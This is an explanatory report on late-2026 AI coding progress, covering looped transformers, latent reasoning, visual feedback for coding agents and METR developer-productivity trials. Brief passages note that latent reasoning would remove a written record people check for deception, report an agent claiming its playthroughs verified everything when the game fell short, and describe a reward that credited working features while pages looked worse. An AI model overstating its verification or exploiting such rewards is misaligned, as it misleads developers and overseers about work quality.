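One forecast from early 2026 was that the time horizon would return to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of companies' compute. So far the measurements don't show this slowdown. In November 2026, METR estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months, and the leading ECI score has risen at a steady pace since September 2024.

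The doubling time is weak evidence about the last few months, because it is based on a trend across several years of models and would respond slowly to a recent change. In June, METR judged that Claude Mythos 5 was roughly on trend, which is more direct evidence against a slowdown in the first half of the year, though not fully independent. The forecast also covers 2027, so it could still prove right.

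Even then, models would keep their earlier gains. After two years of doubling every three and a half months, the time horizon would be about ten times longer than after two years of doubling every seven months.

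## Could looped models or latent reasoning produce the next jump?

If reinforcement learning becomes too expensive to expand quickly, a change in how models compute might bring the next jump. The two main candidates are looped models, which apply the same layers several times before producing each token, and latent reasoning, which carries intermediate computation in a model's internal vectors instead of in written words. The published results suggest that these methods improve efficiency, mostly by getting more ability from the same number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts). They show little sign of a step change in coding.

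### How a transformer produces a token

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token of its input and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each vector, and a small network then transforms every vector separately. The vector that comes out of the last layer at the end of the text is the last hidden state, h. The model uses it to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

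probabilities = softmax(W h)

W is a table of weights that gives each possible token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the layers again to get the next one.

The amount of computation per token is therefore almost fixed. A model with 24 layers uses all 24 whether it is predicting a closing bracket, which is easy, or the first token of a bug fix, which may be hard. It can spend more computation on a problem only by producing more tokens, which is why written reasoning helps. But if a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before a 50-token answer, it needs 1,050 passes through its layers instead of 50. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) points out that most reasoning tokens only keep the sentences fluent, while a few require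 difficult planning.

A model also discards information when it writes out a token. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two looped models called Ouro. In the smaller one, the last hidden state contains 2,048 numbers, but the choice of one token from a vocabulary of 49,152 conveys less than 16 bits. In an ordinary transformer, later passes can look up what each layer computed for earlier tokens, but the last layer's result gets back to the first layer only as the chosen token. Looped models and latent reasoning both send results back without first turning them into a token.

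### Running the same layers again

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, divide a looped model into three parts. The opening layers P turn the input tokens x into vectors e. The block of layers R then runs r times, and the closing layers C produce the probabilities p:

e = P(x)

s₀ = random numbers

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, 2, …, r

p = C(sᵣ)

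Here s is the hidden state that the loop keeps revising. The block receives e again on every loop, so the input is always available to it. An old method for calculating square roots has the same form. To find the square root of 2, you start with a guess s and repeatedly replace it with (s + 2/s)/2. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then 1.417, then 1.414. Every step uses the same rule and the number 2, and any positive starting guess leads to the same answer. Geiping and colleagues start from random numbers to encourage their model to reach the same answer from any starting point.

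Looping saves parameters but not computation. One looped model has two opening layers, four looped layers and two closing layers. With 32 loops, it does 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers of computation using the parameters of only eight. It has 3.5 billion parameters, but at 32 loops each token takes about as much computation as in a standard model with 50 billion.

*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) compares models with and without loops while keeping computation roughly constant. Its main models all do 20 layers of computation per token. At a given width, the version with eight loops has 31% as many parameters as the version without loops, but needs about 7% more computation.

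Fewer parameters take up less memory, which matters on small devices, and require less communication between chips during training. But loops can also add to memory use, because a transformer caches its results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and a model with four loops needs four times as much cache. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro could write its answers using only the last loop's cache with little loss of accuracy, but needed all four caches while reading the prompt. This is a drawback for coding agents, which read far more text than they write.

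### Deciding when to stop

The simplest looped models run a fixed number of loops, while others stop early on easy tokens. Geiping and colleagues' model can stop when its next-token probabilities barely change from one loop to the next. With this rule, it took an average of 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. Its score on a conversation test fell only slightly, from 5.63 to 5.56.

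Ouro instead has a small network, called a gate, that learns when to stop. After loop t, the gate gives a probability λₜ of stopping there if the model hasn't stopped already. The total probability of stopping by loop n is:

1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ)

The model stops at the first loop where this total reaches a threshold set by the developer. If the gate gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the totals are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.84, so with a threshold of 0.8 the model stops after three loops. A lower threshold saves more computation but makes the model more likely to stop too soon.

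The gate is hard to train because later loops usually give better predictions, so it tends towards always using the maximum number. Zhu and colleagues countered this by rewarding the gate for spreading its choices across different numbers of loops. They then froze the rest of the model and trained the gate to continue only when another loop would noticeably improve the prediction. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the smaller Ouro model scored about 66% with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with 67% when it always used four.

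### From Universal Transformers to Ouro

Looped models are almost as old as the transformer. In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) replaced the stack of different layers with one repeated block and let the number of repeats vary by token. They tested the model on 20 types of question about short stories. When they trained a separate model for each type, an ordinary transformer got 15.2% of the questions wrong and the looped one 0.21%. The looped model also used more steps when the answer depended on more facts from the story, averaging 2.3 steps for one fact and 3.8 for three.

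Looping attracted less interest as language models grew, because parameters also store knowledge. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off by training models of up to about a billion parameters on the same 250 billion tokens. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The other columns show accuracy in percent.

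| Model | Perplexity | Recalling facts | Mathematics word problems | Simple reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, looped twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 24 layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |

The looped model does as much computation as the 24-layer model but has parameters for only 12 layers. It was worse at predicting text and recalling facts but better at mathematics and simple reasoning tasks. Some of the simple tasks resemble reading code, such as working out the value of `d` given `a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b`. But a model with only eight layers, looped three times, had no advantage in mathematics. It scored 28.4%, slightly below the 24-layer model.

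Saunshi and colleagues also proved that a looped model can, in theory, reproduce T steps of written reasoning with T loops. In their experiments, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of layers applied, so doubling the loops adds about the same number of percentage points each time, but also doubles the computation in the looped layers.

Some of the benefit may not require loops. Saunshi and colleagues trained an ordinary 24-layer model while pushing the weights of its layers to resemble each other. It scored 36.4% on the mathematics problems, better than the looped model in the table, and its perplexity was as good as the standard model's. This method saves no parameters, but a company with plenty of memory might still prefer it.

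Geiping and colleagues trained a much larger looped model, Huginn, on 800 billion tokens. They chose the number of loops at random during training, with an average of about 32, so that the model would work with different numbers of loops. They also trained a version that went through the block only once. After 180 billion tokens each, the looped model solved 9% of GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and the other solved 2%. But the looped model used far more computation, so this comparison doesn't show that adding loops is a better use of computation than adding layers.

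Ouro, from ByteDance and several universities, increased the training data to 7.7 trillion tokens. Its two models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and use four loops. Zhu and colleagues report that the models match standard models two to three times their size on most benchmarks. In smaller experiments, they found that a model stores about two bits of knowledge per parameter with or without loops, so the gains must come from using knowledge better. For coding, this suggests that loops would help a model trace how data moves through a program more than remember a library's functions, which an agent can look up.

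### How well do looped models write code?

HumanEval and MBPP are benchmarks of short Python problems. The table compares Ouro with Qwen3, a family of standard models. Both were tested before the final training that turns them into assistants. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of loops gives a rough measure of the computation per token.

| Model | Parameters × loops | HumanEval | MBPP |
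|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.7 billion | 66.5% | 68.0% |
| Ouro 1.4B | 5.6 billion | 74.4% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 billion | 77.4% | 78.8% |
| Ouro 2.6B | 10.4 billion | 78.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | 84.8% | 79.0% |

The Ouro models are very good at code for their number of parameters, but no better than standard models for their computation per token. The smaller one needs more computation than Qwen3 4B but scores lower on both HumanEval and MBPP. The larger one needs about 30% more than Qwen3 8B but scores six points lower on HumanEval and about the same on MBPP.

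Looped models look better on training computation. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so by a rough count the larger Ouro model took less than a third as much training computation as Qwen3 8B. But the models were also trained on different data, so we can't tell how much of this reduction came from the loops.

Huginn's results show that more loops help with code only up to a point. It solved 23% of HumanEval at 32 loops, ahead of standard general-purpose models from the same period but behind StarCoder2, a model of similar size trained for programming. *Best-of-Depth* (2026) describes training Huginn further on 20,000 Python examples and testing it with different numbers of loops. When the training targeted only the last loop, the model solved almost nothing at the lowest loop count listed. On two sets of problems, it solved 27.4% and 30.2% at the second-highest count, and 26.8% and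 31.4% at the highest.

The programs from different depths didn't all fail on the same problems. When *Best-of-Depth* counted a problem as solved if any of six depths produced a working program, those last scores rose to 34.8% and 39.2%. A coding agent could use this by running tests on each program and keeping one that passes, but it can already do the same with several attempts from an ordinary model.

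Better ways of choosing tokens can also save some of the extra computation that looping requires. The method in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) let looped models match or beat their usual results on mathematics and code with half as many loops. This also suggests that a method needing less computation can replace most of what many of the later loops contributed.

These tests are very different from the work of a coding agent, which has to navigate a project and respond to errors. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) comes closer, with tasks that combine several tool calls. It reports improvements for Ouro and for ordinary models converted to use loops. Calling the right tools in the right order is part of an agent's job, but this is still weak evidence about whether a looped model could finish a two-hour programming task.

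### What another loop is worth

*Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) includes a formula for how many parameters a standard model would need to match a looped one:

N_eff = N + κ₁ N_loop (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/κ₂))

N is the model's number of parameters, N_loop is the number inside the loop, R is the number of loops, and κ₂ sets how quickly the gain from looping levels off. With one loop, N_eff equals N. However many loops the model uses, N_eff can't exceed N + κ₁ N_loop.

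In a hypothetical example, a model has 10 billion parameters, 8 billion of them in the loop, κ₁ is 0.5, and κ₂ is 1. Computation is again measured in parameters multiplied by loops.

| Loops | Equivalent parameters | Computation per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| 2 | 12.5 billion | 18 billion |
| 3 | 13.5 billion | 26 billion |
| 4 | 13.8 billion | 34 billion |

The second loop is worth 2.5 billion extra parameters. The fourth costs just as much computation and is worth only 0.3 billion.

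Looping also has diminishing returns in real models. *Looping Beyond Twice* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied looped mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many small networks, called experts. In comparisons that held computation fixed, extra loops soon stopped helping and could make results worse. The paper notes that earlier work usually settled on two loops for this reason. Extra loops failed partly because each one made the numbers in the hidden state more variable, until the process became unstable. The model also kept choosing the same experts, so later loops mostly repeated what earlier ones had done. The paper proposes limiting the size of each loop's changes and letting every loop choose its experts separately.

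*Parcae* (2026) is more encouraging, reporting that the best use of a larger training budget is to increase both the number of loops and the amount of data. Both findings can be right, because extra loops may be a good way to improve a model that has to stay small, even if a company with enough memory would do better to add parameters.

Newer designs try to keep the benefit of loops while reducing training data or response time. *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (Bai, 2026) reports that a standard design needed 1.7 times as many training tokens as a looped model with 700 million parameters to predict text equally well. A larger looped model, with 3 billion parameters, scored 2.1 percentage points higher than its standard counterpart across ten tasks. *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (Bosselut, 2026) describes a way to make looped models respond faster. The model drafts several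 tokens at once after only a few loops, then checks them using the full number of loops. This made looped models up to 7.5 times as fast without changing the quality of their output. A faster coding agent would save developers time, but the added speed wouldn't help it solve harder problems.

### Training problems

Looped models are harder to train than standard ones, because a small error in the block repeats on every loop. Geiping and colleagues' first large run failed when the hidden states of all the tokens became nearly identical. In their second, the model learned not to use the extra loops, so it did equally well with one or 32. The third succeeded after they changed how the layers keep their numbers in range and made each training update much smaller. Zhu and colleagues began training Ouro with eight loops but cut them to four because the model's error kept jumping.

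Researchers are making progress on these problems. *Parcae* introduces a design that keeps the loop stable and reduces sudden jumps in error. *Loop-μP* (2026) gives a rule for scaling each layer's contribution as developers add loops.

A model may not benefit from more loops than it was trained with. The larger Ouro reasoning model solved 70% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition with three loops, 65% with the four it was trained with, and 39% with eight. So a developer can't count on getting better results on a hard bug just by adding loops.

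Training looped models with reinforcement learning may be the biggest obstacle to a jump, since most recent gains in coding seem to depend on reinforcement learning. *Recurrent Self-Improvement* (2026) explains how the usual method, GRPO, applies to these models. The model writes its attempts using the final loop, and training then uses the reward to adjust the shared layers through all the loops. This works in principle, but each attempt takes more compute, and training on long coding tasks already needs many attempts.

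Zhu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on Ouro and got no significant improvement. The software used to generate attempts quickly requires every token to take the same path through the model, which conflicts with letting some tokens stop looping early. Training still didn't help when they fixed the number of loops at four. They suspect that such small models had little left to gain after extensive earlier training, so the failure isn't strong evidence against loops. But we can't assume that looped models would gain as much from reinforcement learning as standard models did.

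### Feeding thoughts back as vectors

Latent reasoning can also extend across steps, replacing some of the tokens a model would otherwise write. Hao and colleagues developed the best-known version, Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought). After reading a question, the model uses its last hidden state directly as the next input instead of converting it into a token, and repeats this for a set number of steps before writing its answer. Each of these hidden states, called a continuous thought, still requires a full pass through the layers, so Coconut saves computation only if it uses fewer thoughts than the tokens they replace.

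Hao and colleagues trained Coconut in stages, starting with examples that included written reasoning. They then replaced the first written step with one or two continuous thoughts, then the first two steps, and so on until no written reasoning remained. All their experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. GSM8K tests mathematics, and ProsQA tests logic by requiring the model to find a path through a network of made-up facts.

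| Method | GSM8K | Tokens or thoughts | ProsQA | Tokens or thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 25.0 | 77.5% | 49.4 |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 8.2 | 97.0% | 14.2 |
| Same training stages, no thoughts | 21.6% | 2.3 | 95.5% | 8.2 |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 2.2 | 76.7% | 8.2 |

Coconut did much better than written reasoning on ProsQA and much worse on GSM8K, though it used fewer steps on both. Hao and colleagues explain its success on ProsQA as a kind of search. A written step commits the model to one path, but a vector can represent several at once, much as a programmer can keep three possible causes of a bug in mind while reading the code. When the researchers made the model write out its next step after one thought, its probabilities were spread over several paths, and after two thoughts they were concentrated on fewer.

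The third row of the table casts doubt on this explanation. A model that went through the same training stages but had no continuous thoughts scored 95.5% on ProsQA, only 1.5 points below Coconut, so most of the advantage over written reasoning must have come from the training stages. On GSM8K, continuous thoughts added 12.5 points, but written reasoning still scored higher. Programming is probably closer to the multi-step calculation in GSM8K than to ProsQA, since programming and calculation both depend on getting a series of intermediate results exactly right.

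### What later work on latent reasoning adds

Theoretical work has since supported part of the search explanation. According to the latest version of Hao and colleagues' paper, Zhu and others showed that continuous thoughts can be more efficient than written ones on certain tasks, because one vector can hold several lines of reasoning. Such proofs show what a model could do, but training may not produce a model that does it.

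Other researchers have tried to make latent reasoning easier to train. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares Coconut with CODI, in which a model learns to match the internal vectors of a version that reasons in words. Its experiments include a model with 4 billion parameters, much larger than GPT-2 but still small by current standards. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes SoftThinking, which feeds back a weighted mixture of possible tokens instead of a hidden state, so the model doesn't have to commit to one token. Coconut and CODI depend on written reasoning during training, so it is unclear how they would learn to solve problems that models can't solve with written reasoning.

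Coconut is also poorly suited to reinforcement learning, which relies on differences between attempts at the same problem. Coconut's thoughts involve no random choice, so every attempt starts with the same reasoning. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes a newer method, NF-CoT, that gives continuous thoughts probabilities and lets the model sample them. This removes one obstacle, but it doesn't show that training would bring gains as large as those from written reasoning.

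The two approaches can also work together. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) proves that, for an idealised computer, a model with L loops needs only about 1/L as many written steps. A calculation that takes 200 written tokens without loops would take 50 with four loops. Each token requires four loops, so total layer computation stays about the same. The shorter output takes up less of the model's context, which matters for agents working on long tasks, and takes less time to write.

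### A step change or an efficiency gain?

Several of these researchers hope that loops will become a third way to improve models, alongside more parameters and more data. As training compute C increases, a model's avoidable prediction error falls roughly as a × C^(−b), and *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) suggests testing whether a design change affects a or b. Most design changes are thought to affect only the constant a, which saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Increasing the exponent b would matter far more, because the proportion saved would grow with scale.

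For example, suppose two designs start out equally good, but b is 0.05 for the first and 0.06 for the second. After a hundredfold increase in compute, the first would need 2.5 times as much compute as the second to match it. After a millionfold increase, it would need about 16 times as much. A design that improved only a would have the same advantage at every amount of compute.

Bai's 1.7-fold saving in training tokens looks more like a change in the constant, though results from a few small models aren't enough to be sure. Even if the saving held for the largest models and the loops added no computation, it would be worth less than five months of growth in training compute, at the rate of about fourfold a year that Epoch AI estimated in 2025.

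No developer of a frontier model appears to have confirmed using looped layers or continuous thoughts. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats claims about the model's architecture as rumours. The clearest example of looping in a large coding model is in the *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a 40-billion-parameter version that runs its shared layers twice. If developers moved reasoning out of written words, people would lose a record they can now check for signs of mistakes or deception.

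An efficiency gain could still contribute to a threshold effect, for instance by making it practical for an agent to check every step. But to show a step change, a large looped model would have to clearly beat a standard one on long programming tasks, with the same training compute and after reinforcement learning. The results so far come mostly from models with a few billion parameters or fewer, on short problems that leading models already solve easily.

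## What could better vision and screen use add to coding?

Better vision would let a coding agent find faults in its own work that it would otherwise miss. An agent that reads only text can run a test suite, but it can't see that a button covers the price next to it. In two tests that compared the same system with and without visual feedback, the feedback raised scores by about three percentage points. Vision could matter more for interfaces, 3D models and games, where a person would otherwise have to look at every version.

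### How a model reads an image

A language model works on vectors, so software has to turn a picture into vectors before the model can use it. A common method starts by cutting the image into small squares called patches. A screenshot of 1,280 by 800 pixels, cut into squares 32 pixels wide, gives 40 × 25 = 1,000 patches. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a patch is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The model turns this list, p, into a vector v:

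v = E p + u

E is a table of weights learned in training, and u is a vector that marks the patch's position in the image. A network called an image encoder then mixes information between the patches, so the vector for one corner of a button can reflect the whole button. A final step converts the resulting vectors to the same size as the language model's token vectors.

The language model receives these 1,000 vectors in one sequence with the tokens of the developer's request. Training on images paired with text teaches its attention layers to connect the words "checkout button" with the patches that show the button.

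Small details are easy to lose. A vertical line one pixel wide accounts for only 96 of the 3,072 numbers in a patch, and it may vanish if the harness shrinks a large screenshot to save tokens. At 1,000 vectors per frame, six seconds of video at 30 frames a second would produce 180,000 vectors, so an agent that checks an animation has to choose which frames to look at.

### From a request to a corrected page

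Willison (2026), in *One-shotting a Raccoon Heist game using Claude Fable 5*, describes a complete visual feedback loop. He gave the model two images from 2022, one with a written game concept and one with a picture of raccoons on a heist, and asked for a 3D browser game that also worked on phones. The agent then went through these steps:

1. It wrote a first version of the game.
2. It opened the game in the Chromium browser, using Playwright, a tool that lets a program operate a browser.
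3. It took screenshots at desktop and phone widths.
4. It examined the screenshots and found that the raccoon was invisible at phone widths.
5. It changed the code and confirmed that the raccoon now appeared.

A test that checked only the raccoon's coordinates could have passed, because the fault was in what the player saw.

Screenshots don't show every fault in an interface either. On the game's win screen, an element covered the whole display and blocked every tap on the button for the next night. The agent found this by playing the game through automatically. *FronTalk* (2026), a benchmark for building websites over several rounds of conversation, uses a similar check. An agent explores each finished site as a new user would and attempts tasks of its own choosing, because a screenshot captures only one state of a page.

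Agents can also miss faults in the screenshots they review. Willison (2026), in *Moonlight & Mayhem*, gave the same request to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The agent reviewed screenshots as it worked but delivered a game in which each raccoon had a giant black eyeball floating over its head. The agent fixed this after Willison pointed it out.

This loop automates opening a program, looking at it on several screen sizes and clicking through it, but it doesn't establish whether the program is the right one to build. The concept described a team of thieving raccoons, but Fable 5 built a game in which one raccoon collects coins and fish while two others stand by a dumpster as decoration. The agent reported that its automated playthroughs had verified everything, but Willison found the game easy and boring.

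### The same system with and without sight

*How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?* (Zhou, Ban and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on drawing 200 pictures by writing code. In one version of the test, the model received only messages from running the code. In the other, it also saw the picture after each turn. A vision model then checked each picture against a list of questions about the requested objects, text and layout. The pictures met 83.0% of the requirements without visual feedback and 85.6% with it.

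The model could do so well without seeing the picture because drawing code contains the positions, sizes and colours of the shapes, so it can work out much of the picture from the text. But the checklist mostly measures whether the requested things are present, so seeing the picture might improve its appearance without changing the score. More rounds of looking and correcting didn't help much. When Zhou and colleagues allowed four times as much refinement, an AI judge preferred the longer run only 50.5% of the time.

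*Coding with Eyes* (2026) tested programs with graphical interfaces. Its system resolved 24.8% of tasks with text alone and 27.6% when it could look at the interface while searching for bugs. Also giving the repair agent a screenshot of the bug raised the rate only to 28.3%. Most of the benefit therefore came from finding bugs, and a written description was nearly as good as a screenshot for fixing them.

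The form of the feedback also matters. *LiveWorkspace* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 one round to repair web pages that should have matched a design:

| Feedback to the model | Faults repaired | Page elements newly broken, per page |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of the design and the current page | 11.8% | 4.9 |
| Screenshots | 34.0% | 14.6 |
| Descriptions plus a list of the differences | 46.3% | 5.1 |

The model repaired more faults with screenshots than with the two descriptions, but it broke about three times as many other elements. It did better on repairs with a structured list of differences, and caused little extra damage. This favours harnesses that use vision to locate a fault and then describe it precisely in text.

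One model can write the code while another looks at the page. To reduce costs, *WebGen-Agent* (2025) pairs a strong coding model with a smaller open-source vision model that reviews the screenshots. Developers could therefore get some of the benefit of better vision before their preferred coding model improves at it.

### Benchmarks for visual coding and computer use

*SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024) extended the SWE-bench method to problems with visual elements. It has 619 tasks from 17 JavaScript projects, including tools for web design, charts and maps. The best system in 2024 solved only 12.2% of them, but that result is too old to show how well current models would do.

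Other benchmarks ask models to turn a design into code. Zhang and Li (2026), in *AnimWeb-Bench*, recorded 124 real web pages whose elements move as the page loads. A model receives the video and the page's images and icons, and has to write a single file that reproduces the page. Part of the score measures how well the components match:

structure score = total similarity of matched components / (R + G − M)

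R is the number of components in the original page, G is the number in the generated page, and M is the number of matched pairs. Suppose the original has ten components, the generated page has nine, and eight of them match with an average similarity of 0.9. The score is 7.2 / 11, or 0.65, because missing and extra components both lower it.

A separate score tracks each component from frame to frame and compares its position, size, speed and appearance. If a banner should slide in over one second but jumps into place, the first and last frames can match perfectly while the speed is wrong. Zhang and Li tested 14 models and three coding agents and found that movement was much harder to reproduce than static appearance, especially when the movement was fast and continuous. The agents did better when they inspected individual frames and saw their own page rendered. The scores correlated fairly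 well with 400 blind human comparisons (0.67 to 0.74).

Computer-use benchmarks test whether a model can operate software through its screen. OSWorld-Verified has 369 tasks on a live Ubuntu desktop, such as editing spreadsheets and changing settings, and gentic.news gives the human baseline as 72.4%. According to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% in August, and the best agent system reached 90.2%. These scores leave little room for the benchmark to measure further improvement. Fable 5 got its score without an accessibility tree, a text description of the buttons and fields on a screen.

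On its successor, OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so failures fell by a fifth. In a simulation of response times, the average task took about 40 minutes, down from 75. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9%, with partial credit and a 500-step limit.

These scores measure how well a model uses software, not how well it writes it, but the same skill lets an agent test a program that has no test suite. OpenAI says that Astra can install software, troubleshoot problems it sees on the screen and check that every function works on a website it has built. Operating a program this way is still slow, so it makes most sense for finding faults that faster tests can't detect.

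### Games and 3D models in autumn 2026

Willison's third turning point is the best-documented case of agents taking on more visual work. A 3D model in a browser game can consist entirely of code. The guard dog in the raccoon game has a stretched sphere for a body, cylinders for legs and a ring for a collar, each with coordinates written by the AI model. Willison first noticed that AI models were good at building 3D objects this way with Fable 5, and saw a larger improvement with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and the Gemini 4 models.

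Models could make something that looked like a game more easily than they could make one that was fun to play. GPT-5.6 Sol's raccoon game had a better plot than Fable 5's, in which the player rescues two crewmates from a museum, but Willison found Sol's game dull after 90 seconds. In September he was still reassuring an audience that designing enjoyable games took a human.

Willison (2026) changed his mind because of Battle Drones, a strategy game he had begun with Fable 5 in July. He first asked Opus 5.5 to improve the graphics and gameplay, and the result looked good but soon bored him. He then told it to "Make it a LOT more fun", this time in a Claude Code mode that coordinates many agents at once. The agents worked overnight, and he judged the results "spectacular". Another overnight run rebuilt the game in 3D.

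Vision probably wasn't what made Battle Drones fun. The agents ran over a thousand simulated matches and used the results to rebalance the game. According to the release notes that Claude wrote, the share of matches still undecided after 25 minutes fell from 14% to 0.9%, and the share of wins by a side that had been far behind rose from 24% to 46%. Agents can read these results as numbers. The same model also made both the boring version and the fun one, so the improvement came partly from a more specific request and far more computation.

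Willison's other October games had mixed results:

- **Tree Appreciator**, a spot-the-difference game, came from a single prompt in the ordinary Claude app. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged "game-design"*, says that Opus 5.5 spent just over three hours on it.
- **Emberwick**, a fantasy game with a 15-minute story, needed repeated playtesting because characters were sometimes in the wrong place to complete a quest. He found the ending moving.
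- **Quarter Sun Cove**, a pumpkin-farming game, took the agents nearly two days, and he still wasn't convinced by how it played.

None of these projects took more than four hours of his own time. When he gave the first Emberwick prompts to GPT-6 Pro, the game looked great but didn't play nearly as well.

This is one developer's experience in a field he says he knows almost nothing about, and he judged for himself what was fun. He didn't repeat the August request with Opus 5.5, so the before-and-after comparison isn't controlled. He has met others with similar experiences, which makes a real improvement more likely, but Emberwick's bugs suggest that models weren't yet dependable at larger games.

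The 3D results also depend on style. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra build scenes in Blender, a 3D modelling program, and an AI judge compared them with pictures from GPT-image-1, an older image generator. Astra's scenes won 76.5% of the comparisons for designs and symbols, but none for people or natural scenes. Willison's games use simple, angular shapes, which suit a model that builds objects from spheres and cylinders.

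### How much programming depends on sight?

Much software has no visual output. Better vision would add little to work on servers, databases and libraries, which developers specify and test in text. Even in games, much of the useful feedback is text. Jacob Sansbury, whose online game Spawn relies on a swarm of agents, told readers of an article quoted by Willison that about 60% of the work starts from a production error, a bug report, something odd in the logs or a feature request.

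Vision could be worth more to developers than the small average gains in benchmark scores suggest. A raccoon that is invisible on phones ruins a game for phone users, and without visual checks by the agent, a person has to open every version to find such a fault. An agent that catches it first saves that person time. But agents still miss faults like giant eyeballs, so developers have to keep checking, and for now visual checks mostly reduce the number of corrections they have to request.

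Vision could bring a larger gain through training, because it makes more kinds of work checkable. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to build web pages, with part of the reward coming from an agent that operates them. Adding this reward raised accuracy on a website benchmark from 48.8 to 52.2, but the appearance score fell from 81.5 to 71.3, because the model could be rewarded for working features even when its pages looked worse. Comparing each page with reference screenshots raised the appearance score above its starting level. It also raised accuracy to 56.8 when the references came from GPT-5.5, and to 55.5 when they came from the model's own earlier pages, so the model improved at visual work even without a stronger model to imitate. However, these results come from web pages and small games, where a fault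 is usually visible within a few clicks.

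## How much faster do developers work with AI?

An agent that finds its own mistakes should save a developer time, but only studies of people at work can show how much. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI than without it. METR's later evidence points to a speed-up. In a pilot METR published on 30 November 2026, people with a newer model reached the same result on one task 1.8 times as fast as people with an older model. Companies' records show a large increase in code and a much smaller increase in finished software.

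### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 developers. They had contributed for an average of five years to open-source projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add in these projects, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they were free not to use it. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

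Earlier studies had often counted lines of code or pull requests, and AI can raise both without making anyone more productive, for instance by writing longer code or splitting one change into several. METR avoided this by fixing the tasks before the coin flip and measuring working time, including the time spent on changes that reviewers asked for:

change in time = (average time with AI / average time without AI) − 1

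Tasks took an estimated 19% longer with AI than without it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, although it had actually increased it. Outside experts also predicted a cut, with economists expecting 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other ten. Many of the explanations they supported were specific to this setting, so the result doesn't show that AI slowed down programmers in general. For instance, an agent may save a newcomer to a project hours of reading, but someone who has worked on the code for five years needs to read much less of it anyway. The trial also used models released before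 Claude Opus 4.5, the first of Willison's turning points, so it is a poor guide to the agents of 2026. It is much better evidence that developers can misjudge their own speed.

### Why the second trial couldn't measure the speed-up

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR (2026) published the results in February:

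| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taking 18% less time means working 1.22 times as fast. Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference. The change among returning developers is larger than chance would usually produce, but the second figure covers only 10 of the original 16.

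METR calls the new data unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from it. More developers than before refused to take part, because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant compared working without it to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. Another avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

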